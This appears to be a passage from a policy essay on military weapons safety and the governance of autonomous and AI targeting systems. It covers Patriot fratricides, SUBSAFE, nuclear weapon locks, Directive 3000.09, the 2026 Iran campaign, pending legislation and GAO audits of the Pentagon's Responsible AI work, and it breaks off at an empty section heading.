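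On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed, and killed both airmen. The aircraft's identification system, which should have answered the battery's radio challenge with a friendly code, had failed. British investigators also blamed inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft, according to The Register (2004).

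Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby as a safety measure, so that nothing could fire until someone had checked again, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered crews to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but in automatic mode that was enough for the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

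The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, then took away their authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the war. This is strong evidence for the second premise, because the Air Force gave up a useful capability once it no longer trusted the weapon. It was lucky, though, that Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriot needed to stop.

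Until then, however, the Patriot had been both unsafe and effective. It engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, called the Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" in a report that also covered the friendly-fire deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile, so even a system that rarely made errors could easily kill friendly aircrew.

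The Patriot case is evidence against the third premise. Crews trusted the system because the Army had trained them to, even though they had good reasons to doubt it. The identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the problem never got enough support to be fixed properly. Hawley says the Army ignored a paper he wrote in 1992 warning about reliance on automatic mode. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley may be describing his own warning too favourably, but the Board made similar criticisms.

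After the deaths of friendly aircrew, the Army increased oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's identifications. But by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened their training, and similar errors still occurred in operational tests when events departed from the script. Hawley partly blames programme offices that are judged mostly on schedule and funding, which leaves little time to redesign a system after testers find a problem.

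### The Navy's submarines

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is a better example of a force paying for safety. It began after USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators could not establish the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), a Navy engineer's testimony to Congress, gives a likely sequence. A pipe joint in the engine room probably failed and let in seawater. The crew could not reach the equipment to stop it, and spray short-circuited electrical parts and shut down the reactor. The system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks then probably froze, so the submarine could not rise.

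Before the dive, a shipyard had checked 145 of about 3,000 such joints with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the checks did not delay the vessel. About 14 percent of those checked were substandard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. Houston (2020) reports in *USS Thresher* that the yard did not have to repair a joint that failed the new test if it passed the old ones. The schedule had limited the inspection, and critics of military AI fear that deadlines will limit testing in a similar way.

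After the accident the Navy immediately restricted the depth of all its submarines, giving up some capability before it knew what had gone wrong. It created SUBSAFE less than two months later. Seawater pipes now need welded joints, remotely operated valves can quickly stop flooding, and the emergency surfacing system must work at every depth.

The Navy also divided responsibility, so that a programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule while a separate technical authority sets the safety requirements and approves any exception. An independent safety office audits the work. A submarine cannot get its certificate without written evidence for each relevant job, even if the work was done well. This division of responsibility resembles the solution in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which an employer makes different people responsible for speed and safety.

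From 1915 to 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Houston confirmed in 2020 that the Navy had never lost a certified submarine. At the old rate it would have lost about 19 submarines between 1963 and 2020. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, but better designs might explain part of it, since submarines were far cruder in 1915 than in 1963.

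The Navy has nevertheless had to reinforce SUBSAFE repeatedly. A review in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. Sullivan later said that a safety culture is "generally brought on by tragedy" and that organisations grow careless once the people who remember it have left (McKnight, 2019, *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety*). The Navy tries to prevent this with annual training, in which staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

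The programme also has unusually favourable conditions. It covers only flooding and recovery from flooding, which engineers can define precisely, and a pipe joint, unlike an AI system, can't be changed by a software update. The people at risk are the Navy's own sailors, and many of the designers and senior managers go to sea on the trials. Sullivan argues that sailors can focus on their mission only if they trust their submarine, which again ties safety to effectiveness, but he calls mission success a "side benefit" of SUBSAFE and not its purpose. The Navy wrote separate safety rules and gave separate people the power to enforce them, rather than relying on its desire for capable submarines to make them safe.

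### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate order comes and must never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" problem, according to War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Work by Feaver and Scott Sagan remains the most direct attempt to explain how states control nuclear weapons, according to *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (Arceneaux, 2021). An ordinary weapon that fails to fire may lose a battle, and one that fires by accident may kill a crew. Either failure could do far more harm with a nuclear weapon, so these weapons are a severe test of whether a military will accept safety measures that might interfere with use.

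American officers resisted both the locks to prevent unauthorised use and some of the devices to prevent accidents. The locks, called permissive action links, need a code, and an early version could take from 30 seconds to two and a half minutes to open after the correct code was entered. The services also feared that a lock might stop a weapon from working in a war, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the idea of locks.

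President Kennedy overruled them in June 1962, when he ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those that allied forces would use. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* reprints a description of his order. Locking the whole arsenal took far longer. In 1974 the defence secretary found that some short-range weapons still had no locks. In 1981 about half of all American nuclear weapons still had only mechanical locks, and the military did not finish replacing those locks until 1987, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *Permissive action link*.

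Devices that prevented accidents should have been easier to accept than devices that needed a code from a distant superior. Engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, designed a switch that would complete a missile warhead's arming circuit only when it sensed the conditions of a launch, so that a worker who dropped or mishandled the warhead could not arm it. Sandia's staff tactlessly called these switches "goofproofers". Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to a former Sandia engineer whose account the National Security Archive describes. He also recalled senior officials who avoided discussing safety concerns about particular weapons.

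In 1968, after bombers carrying nuclear weapons had crashed in Spain and Greenland, the government set stricter safety standards. Sandia then developed a design with several layers of protection. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the detonators and opens only to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. In a fire, a part that the weapon needs to work fails before the barrier does. Yet until 1990 the military kept older weapons on alert that did not meet the 1968 standards. Nukewatch's *Case study* blames this on evasion and "entrenched interests, both bureaucratic and military".

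Bob Peurifoy, who became director of weapon development at Sandia in 1973, read the accident reports and concluded that the country was "living on borrowed time". He required the new design in every future weapon, but Sandia's own management was unreceptive when he proposed upgrading existing weapons, according to the *Case study*. Opponents worried that an upgrade would imply that Sandia had been wrong about safety for years.

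A calculation shows why it is easy to put off reducing such a risk. Suppose a force has 1,000 older weapons, and each has a one in a million chance per year of detonating by accident. Over 20 years, the force has about a 2 percent chance of an accidental detonation, which is alarming. But an officer who holds his post for three years has only a 0.3 percent chance of seeing one, while an upgrade would certainly require him to find the money and explain why weapons are away from their units. No American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, so officials could always point to that record.

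### Who is harmed, and how often

Armed forces respond most strongly to failures that are frequent, visible and harmful to their own people, because they can learn from them and the survivors are colleagues who will complain. An army has good reason to pay for a drone that works in rain and doesn't attack its own trucks. Soldiers could lose trust in a drone that fails at either, just as headquarters staff could lose trust in a language model that pursues the wrong objective.

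Armed forces have less reason of their own to want safe weapons when the people harmed are outsiders. The munition that flies on when jammed gains 15 intended hits for every 3 unintended ones, so a commander will prefer it unless he counts each unintended hit as worse than the loss of five intended ones. He may well do so if the three are trucks from his own brigade, but he may not if they are a farmer's tractors, unless the law, his conscience or his superiors make him. Toner listed civilian casualties and friendly fire together, and a commander may sincerely want to avoid both, but friendly fire directly reduces his fighting strength. It is also reported more reliably, because his own side counts its dead.

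The nuclear case shows that armed forces can fail to guard against rare disasters even when the victims would be on their own side. SUBSAFE guards against the loss of submarines, but the US Navy had lost 16 of them before the programme began. An AI system might cause its first very serious accident without so many earlier losses to serve as warnings. There might also be warnings that go unheeded, as with the Patriot, whose problems appeared repeatedly in exercises without the Army acting on them.

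The argument that safe weapons are more effective gives the least support to constraints that forbid a useful action. Preventing a munition from firing at a hospital does not make it more effective, and makes it less effective if the enemy hides a headquarters there. A force may still want the constraint because it obeys the law or fears losing allies, but these reasons are separate from effectiveness. Armed forces do sometimes impose constraints on themselves that reduce their capability, as the Air Force did when it stopped the Patriots from firing freely. That ban protected the Air Force's own pilots, and it came after two friendly aircraft had been shot down.

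## What American rules on autonomous weapons require and leave out

The Air Force restricted the Patriots only after they had killed friendly aircrew. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is meant to set limits earlier, before an autonomous weapon reaches its users. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and replaced it in 2023 with *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The new version is 24 pages, up from 15, and adds paragraphs on ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise programmes and reviewers. Breaking Defense (2023) found no major new limits in it, and the Pentagon's own news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described its core as unchanged.

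The directive binds the armed services, but it is Pentagon policy, not law, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### Which weapons need senior review

A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. "Any tank of this model" does not count as a specific group because it describes a type. The hypothetical loitering munition is therefore semi-autonomous if an officer can only send it against a column that a scout has just reported, and autonomous if the officer can also send it to look for tanks in a valley.

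Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The programme must stop if they refuse.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
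|---|---|---|
| Munition that can attack only a tank formation chosen by an officer | No | A person selects the targets |
| Munition that searches for any tank of one model | Yes | The munition selects the targets |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | No | It defends people against objects, and an operator can intervene |
| The same gun, set to fire at people | Yes | The exemption covers only "materiel" targets |
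| Drone that chooses enemy radars to jam | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Cyberweapon, mine or software that only recommends targets | No | The directive does not apply |

The exemption for defensive weapons is practical because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. But a Patriot in automatic mode that defends a base against missiles also seems to qualify, and Patriots in that mode killed three friendly aircrew in 2003. The exemption is based on the assumption that an operator can step in before the weapon does unacceptable damage, and the Patriot crews did not step in before those deaths.

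The directive has excluded cyberweapons since 2012, so software that picked its own targets and cut the power to a hospital would not need the review it requires. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed cyberweapons.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change "substantially". The directive sets no measure of a substantial change. If a programme updates its software every month, its managers would have to make that judgement with each update, and a manager in a hurry has a reason to decide that the change is not substantial.

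### What the reviewers must verify

The reviewers use one checklist before development, which mainly covers designs and plans, and another before fielding, which covers what the programme has built and tested.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Trials have demonstrated it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
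| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned use take account of it | No separate item, though the tests must reflect the possible harm |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safety and security features are in place, and somebody is monitoring for changes |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
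| Correction of faults | No separate item | Tests have demonstrated fast reprogramming |
| Operators | No separate item | They have training and can understand the weapon and switch it off |
| Law | Preliminary review | Completed review |

A munition whose makers had never tested it under jamming ought to fail these requirements, but the checklists contain no numbers. Tests must "assess" reliability, which a weapon could satisfy with a poor result, so the three officials decide how reliable it has to be. Elsewhere the directive makes the research under secretary responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Those thresholds would be better evidence of the Pentagon's priorities than the checklists are.

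The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary doesn't define this phrase. Reviewers look for human judgement in the planning and use of the weapon as a whole. A person doesn't have to approve every target, because the directive allows weapons that select targets by themselves. An officer could exercise judgement by choosing where and when to attack and what type of vehicle to target before launching the munition.

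That might be enough in a desert where the only vehicles are tanks, but it is much less convincing in a valley full of farms, where the munition may meet a tractor the officer never considered. Under the word "appropriate", reviewers can demand more control in the valley, but they don't have to. A munition that loses its radio link also doesn't have to shut down, as long as it keeps to the intended time, area and other limits.

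The testing rules apply to more weapons than the senior review does. They cover every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including defensive ones, whatever type of contract the Pentagon buys it under. Testers must analyse unexpected behaviour and check that the software resists cyberattack. After a weapon's first operational tests, they must also check that later changes haven't weakened its critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says this includes changes from machine learning, so a weapon that learns in service would have to be tested again.

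Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause covers the reviews and their checklists but does not mention the separate rules on testing and legal review, so a weapon with a waiver should still go through both. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through one as of 2019, and in January 2023 a Pentagon official would not say whether any had. Reviews may have taken place in secret. Programmes may also have kept their weapons semi-autonomous to avoid review, in which case the directive restrained them without officials having to reject any weapon.

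### A revision past its deadline

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The memorandum replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum, which contained the safety practices and renewable waivers for high-impact uses. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the change as a decisive shift from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

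Besides speed, the memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, according to a passage quoted by the Associated Press. A summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government, also lists rigorous testing and the continued responsibility of commanders at every level. How much these general aims limit a weapon depends on whether the revised directive turns them into tests that a programme can fail.

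The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without announcing it.

CSIS argues that a revision will matter only if it updates the definition of an autonomous weapon system. The current definition depends on what a weapon does rather than what kind of object it is. This makes the definition flexible, but a software update could turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one. The present rules would then require senior review of the drone, which would happen only if somebody noticed the change and reported it.

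Other work on autonomous weapons has moved faster. On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The office in charge will also try a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army wants to speed up fielding of autonomous fires (artillery and similar weapons) by fiscal 2028. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders had set more deadlines by 2 December. If the command starts work before the revision appears, its first weapons will either be subject to rules that the president has already called out of date or receive waivers.

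In April 2026, the Joint Staff approved a new edition of its doctrine on choosing targets. The new edition is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the public can read only the 2018 edition. Bloomberg reviewed the new edition and reported on it in June, in an article NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to Bloomberg, the Joint Staff says that a human now starts each action, and it expects AI to start actions in future while people monitor them. It adds that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

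That sentence is a forecast in a chapter on the future and doesn't authorise any weapon. It also doesn't contradict Directive 3000.09, which has allowed autonomous weapons since 2012. In the same document, the Joint Staff warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't supply them. The new edition also has more on avoiding harm to civilians.

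A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official described a stricter practice than the rules require. After the necessary reviews, the Pentagon could abandon that practice without violating its own directive.

### Safeguards in faster procedures

A new instruction on military software is better evidence that the Pentagon can speed up work while keeping a safeguard. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September. It encourages programmers to use AI because this delivers software faster, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. But a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a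 function critical to safety or security.

The instruction requires that code from an AI tool be considered unverified, however good the tool is, and that it go through the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code. Programmers remain accountable for the code and must record which models and significant datasets they used, so that investigators can later trace a fault. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that the review must check for subtle bugs and effects on safety as well as security holes.

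Suppose the munition's programmers use an AI tool to rewrite the code that disarms it when it loses its link. The instruction lets them generate the new code in minutes, but a person must read and approve it before they add it to the munition. As a formal instruction, it has more force than the Responsible AI tenets, which a GAO official described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) as a memo.

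If AI tools double the amount of safety-critical code and the number of human reviewers stays the same, reviewers will have half as much time for each change. Code review also can't find every fault in a target recogniser, because its behaviour depends more on its training data than on code a person can read. For AI products themselves, the instruction relies on performance benchmarks that officials must check before deployment and monitor afterwards. It lets each part of the Pentagon decide which risks it needs to reduce.

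The Pentagon took a different approach in a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the memo as an attempt to reform lengthy approvals. Many such weapons could qualify for the directive's defensive exemption, so ordinary safety and legal reviews are the main checks on them. Lawyers should now generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same weapon for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

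Ending duplicate reviews does little harm to safety, but other parts of the memo push officials towards approval. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and anyone who refuses a request must send written reasons to a task force. The announcement includes no such requirement for those who approve one. It does include an assurance that the memo authorises no compromise of public safety, but a tired official with an incomplete test report will still find it easier to approve a request than to refuse it.

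### Software that recommends targets

The largest gap in Directive 3000.09 is that it leaves out decision-support systems. The directive does not apply to systems that "are not weapon systems", which excludes the Maven Smart System because it has no warhead or launcher. Maven recommends targets to people, who pass them to the crews of aircraft, ships and missile batteries. The directive does not require a senior official to approve such software, or anyone to demonstrate that its users can exercise appropriate judgement.

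If Maven were classed as part of a weapon, that weapon would have to meet the directive's rules on testing, clear displays and retesting after updates. It would still be exempt from senior review as long as a person selected each target, because it would count as semi-autonomous.

Suppose an autonomous drone identifies a warehouse as a weapons store and destroys it. Because the drone is autonomous, it needed two senior reviews. If a program identifies the same warehouse, an officer approves the strike after ten seconds, and an aircraft carries it out, the program needs neither review, although the officer may have added nothing to the program's identification. His approval is a safeguard only if he has enough time and information to spot a mistake, and the directive does not require anybody to check that he has.

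Commanders who use decision-support systems must still obey the law of war and their rules of engagement, and joint targeting doctrine makes them responsible for doing so whatever automated tool they use. These rules apply to the decision to strike. They give a commander a reason to want accurate software, but a commander can't learn from them whether the software is accurate.

### The campaign against Iran

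The 2026 campaign against Iran shows how much can depend on software that the directive doesn't cover. Kane and Chaudhry report that Maven, working with Claude, produced about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which averages one every 86 seconds. American forces reportedly carried out about 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, repeats press accounts that Claude helped with intelligence assessments, strike planning and simulations of the fighting. The military was using Claude even as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reached a crisis.

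With enough analysts, a headquarters could have checked 1,000 targets in a day. If each target took an analyst 30 minutes, the work would total 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. A large headquarters could easily find that many. Planners may also have studied some of the sites for years before the war. But a headquarters with only two analysts on duty could have given each target less than three minutes.

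The Pentagon hasn't published how long people spent on each of the software's recommendations or how many they rejected. A rejection rate of 10 percent would show that the reviewers were using their own judgement. A rate near zero could mean either that the software was excellent or that people were approving whatever it produced, and only an independent check of the targets could show which.

The deadliest known mistake may have been a strike on an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, Iran. It killed an estimated 120 children, according to Bloomberg. The Pentagon announced an investigation, but no public finding appears to establish whether AI played any part. Maven might have recommended the site, people might have taken it from an old list without using AI, or the weapon might have been aimed at the base and missed. Each explanation would call for a different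 remedy, and a ban on autonomous weapons would address none of them if people chose the target.

More AI might even have helped. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could automatically compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to check, such as a "school" label on a supposed military building. This safeguard would be cheap and would also spare the military a wasted missile. It would not catch a building missing from the public map, and officers would need permission to slow down when a warning appeared.

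The known facts of the campaign therefore support a limited criticism. The Pentagon used AI to choose targets very quickly, under rules that did not require it to show in advance that human review would work at that pace. It is not known whether the review worked, or how many civilians, if any, died because of a software error.

### What Congress could make binding

Three days after Trump's memorandum, Senator Schiff introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, with the same officials conducting the same two reviews. It contains no waiver for urgent military need. If it passed, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive its requirements, because the Board can waive only non-statutory ones.

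Schiff's text is also stricter. A named commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", rather than "appropriate levels" of judgement. Tests would have to include a realistic civilian presence. A supervised defensive weapon would lose its exemption from review if it was intended to operate over a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure. The operational test office would keep a central record of failures and unintended behaviour.

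The strictest clause would allow drones that lose contact with their operators to attack only targets that a person had already selected. The munition that flies on under jamming could no longer make its 15 extra hits or its 3 mistakes, except against vehicles that an operator had picked before the link failed. Drones that can guide themselves to a chosen target would remain legal, but those that select their own targets under jamming would not. Jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy, so critics of the bill could fairly call this a large military disadvantage.

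The bill offers only limited help with the problem that the Iran campaign raised. It covers weapons that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", which seems to describe Maven. But it exempts systems that are not weapon systems, and it doesn't define a weapon system. A separate clause exempts systems whose sole purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets. Maven also ranks targets, so it might not qualify for that exemption, but Pentagon lawyers could still argue that it isn't a weapon system.

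If the bill did apply to Maven, its record-keeping rule would be the most useful part. The Pentagon would have to record how the system selected a target, the logic behind the choice and what its operators did, in enough detail for a later review. An investigator could then find out whether the software had proposed a school as a target and how long an officer had looked at the proposal. The bill also permits, but doesn't require, tests of whether operators have enough time to reject a recommendation.

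Enforcement would depend heavily on the defense secretary, who would have to tell Congress which existing weapons complied and immediately stop using any that didn't. The drafting is confusing because he would also have to submit any justification he had for continuing to use the noncompliant weapons.

The defence authorisation act is a likelier route into law, since Congress passes one every year. The House version for fiscal 2027 addresses the gap most directly. It would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That wording clearly covers Maven, whether or not the system is a weapon. But the Pentagon would write the guidelines, so they could range from a strict test of human review to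 general advice.

The Senate committee approved its own version on 10 June. Its sections on autonomous weapons and AI largely follow proposals by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Another section would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing. The command's testers would probably know these weapons best, but they would work for the commander who wanted to use them. The Navy avoided that arrangement in SUBSAFE by making people outside the programme responsible for safety.

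The two chambers had not agreed on a final act by October. The Pentagon missed all three evaluation deadlines in the previous year's act, so even a binding requirement might not change much quickly.

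## What audits, staffing and test records show

The Pentagon's record with its existing AI guidance gives some idea of what new rules would achieve. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon has applied the six Responsible AI tenets that the deputy secretary of defense set out in a May 2021 memo. A 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 "lines of effort", such as building tools and appointing staff. The Senate asked for the audit in 2024, before Hegseth took office, so it did not begin as a response to his push for speed.

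### Ten projects out of more than 300

GAO surveyed officials in the five main services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command about one AI project per organisation. The ten projects included automatic target recognition and software agents. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). By February 2026 the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the true total was probably higher.

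The table lists the main results, as reported by KJZZ, EconoTimes, Military Times and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), alongside the tenets they most closely relate to.

| Tenet | What it asks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Bodies and procedures that oversee AI | Nine of ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or started to; seven had done the same for oversight activities |
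| Warfighter trust | Training, testing and monitoring, so that users know when to rely on a system | Seven officials said someone would monitor the system continuously after fielding; three did not know |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Attention to risk from design to retirement | Six had identified risks in operational use; four had not |
| Requirements validation | Requirements that reflect the tenets | Four said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets |
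| Responsible AI ecosystem | Sharing of methods inside and outside the Pentagon | Six said more sharing would help them apply the tenets |
| AI workforce | Enough people with the right skills | The central office had filled three of its ten Responsible AI posts |

The result on requirements is the most worrying, because testers have little reason to measure what a requirement leaves out. EconoTimes reports it more strongly than KJZZ, saying that no requirement in these four cases matched the tenets. But a requirement can fail to match the tenets just by omitting them. If the army's requirement for the hypothetical loitering munition specified a range and a hit rate but left out monitoring, it would neither reflect the tenets nor contradict them.

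Some projects may not start from a requirement. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit of purchases across the federal government, found that companies sometimes offered AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it. An agency that buys this way has to add its safety criteria after it has already seen a product it likes.

The three officials who did not know about monitoring did not rule it out. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told the US public radio network NPR, in a story republished by KJZZ, that some of the projects were at an early stage. Even so, monitoring a weapon in service takes data links, storage and people to study the results, which are all easier to include in a design than to add to a finished product.

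The best news in the survey is arguably that six officials had identified operational risks, because system safety starts with finding hazards. A target recogniser with no known risks has probably not been examined thoroughly. The four officials who had identified none may have been working on harmless office tools or on projects that had barely begun, or perhaps nobody had looked for risks.

Nine components had or were creating an oversight body, but only seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities, so at least two had a body, or plans for one, without having taken those steps. Officials also described practical obstacles. A Marine Corps official said that the Pentagon's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much of the work on targeting is presumably done. According to Bot Mutiny, an Air Force official said that suppliers' proprietary models were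 not transparent about their data or algorithms. The Defense Innovation Unit had reported a similar problem with its vendors in 2022.

### What ten answers can prove

GAO chose its ten projects by taking one from each component, which gives Cyber Command the same weight as the Army, and it says that the results do not generalise. Even if it had picked the ten at random, the same answer from four of them would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent of all the Pentagon's AI projects. The officials were also describing their own work, so they had some reason to make it sound orderly.

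Even in a sample of only ten cases, four admissions to the contrary would disprove a claim that every AI project follows the tenets. They also show that a project could go ahead four years after the memo without requirements that reflect it. The tenets are only guidance, so officials who ignored them broke no rule.

The survey can't show whether things are getting better or worse, because GAO has no earlier survey for comparison. Hegseth's January 2026 memo can't explain the answers either, since the survey ended almost five months before he signed it. Only a second survey would show whether his deadlines have since crowded out the tenets. Outsiders could not easily carry one out, because the Pentagon, unlike most federal agencies, does not have to publish a list of its AI uses. For its audit of purchases, GAO had to choose from a classified list of more than 200 activities.

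### A council that stopped meeting

The Responsible AI Working Council, where the Pentagon's components are supposed to solve shared problems with the tenets, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that the division organising it had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks, according to Military Times.

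If that explanation is accurate, some safety work displaced other safety work because a few people had to do all of it, which doesn't fit the critics' argument very well. Still, officials from four components said they ran into problems during the lapse that collaboration would have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, had trouble getting information about other components' practices while building their own oversight system. The council has met again since August 2025, but it has no charter that fixes its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warns that it could lapse again.

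Components also have few other ways to learn from one another. GAO examined 13 AI purchases in depth, four of them by the Pentagon, and found that the agencies were not systematically recording lessons from such purchases. Their policies did not require it. If one programme office learns that a supplier won't accept a contract term on testing, the next office may have to find that out for itself.

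A 2023 memo gave the CDAO ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while it was restructuring. With at least 378 uses of AI, that is at least 126 per person. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the central office writes guidance and the components must apply it with their own staff. But the components rely on that guidance, and officials in the survey said more access to expertise would help them.

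The vacancies would be good evidence that capability comes first if the CDAO had filled its development posts over the same period. Nobody outside the Pentagon seems to have made that comparison, and the Pentagon might struggle to make it. GAO's earlier workforce audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that the Pentagon could not fully identify which of its people worked on AI or which jobs needed AI skills. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), most of the weapon programmes surveyed also reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most had not replaced people who left. An unfilled post for an ethicist may therefore reflect a general staff shortage as much as a reluctance to hire ethicists.

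As of April 2026, the Pentagon had finished 35 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan, or about 55 percent. This is a rough guide to progress at best, because it counts every task equally. One of the first tasks officials completed was to have each component name or hire a Responsible AI lead, which is much easier than, for example, developing a reliable way to test a target recogniser against decoys.

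The Pentagon agreed by email with both of GAO's new recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing needs. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication, too soon to judge its intentions. Its mixed record on older recommendations is more informative. In March 2024 the CDAO introduced an annual review of its AI strategy, and GAO accepted that this met one of its recommendations. Two others were still open in May 2026. Under these, the Pentagon would define who is responsible for what when its organisations collaborate on AI, and would put someone in charge of identifying its AI workforce and set a timeline. GAO now wants Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out both.

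In a letter of 21 September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote of their "growing concern" that agencies had put adopting AI quickly ahead of governing it well, according to Military Times. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the outlet that responsible AI should mean the same thing as operationally effective AI. If he is right, the vacant posts will eventually hurt capability too, but the damage may take years to appear, while the savings in salaries are immediate.

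### The CDAO's new superior

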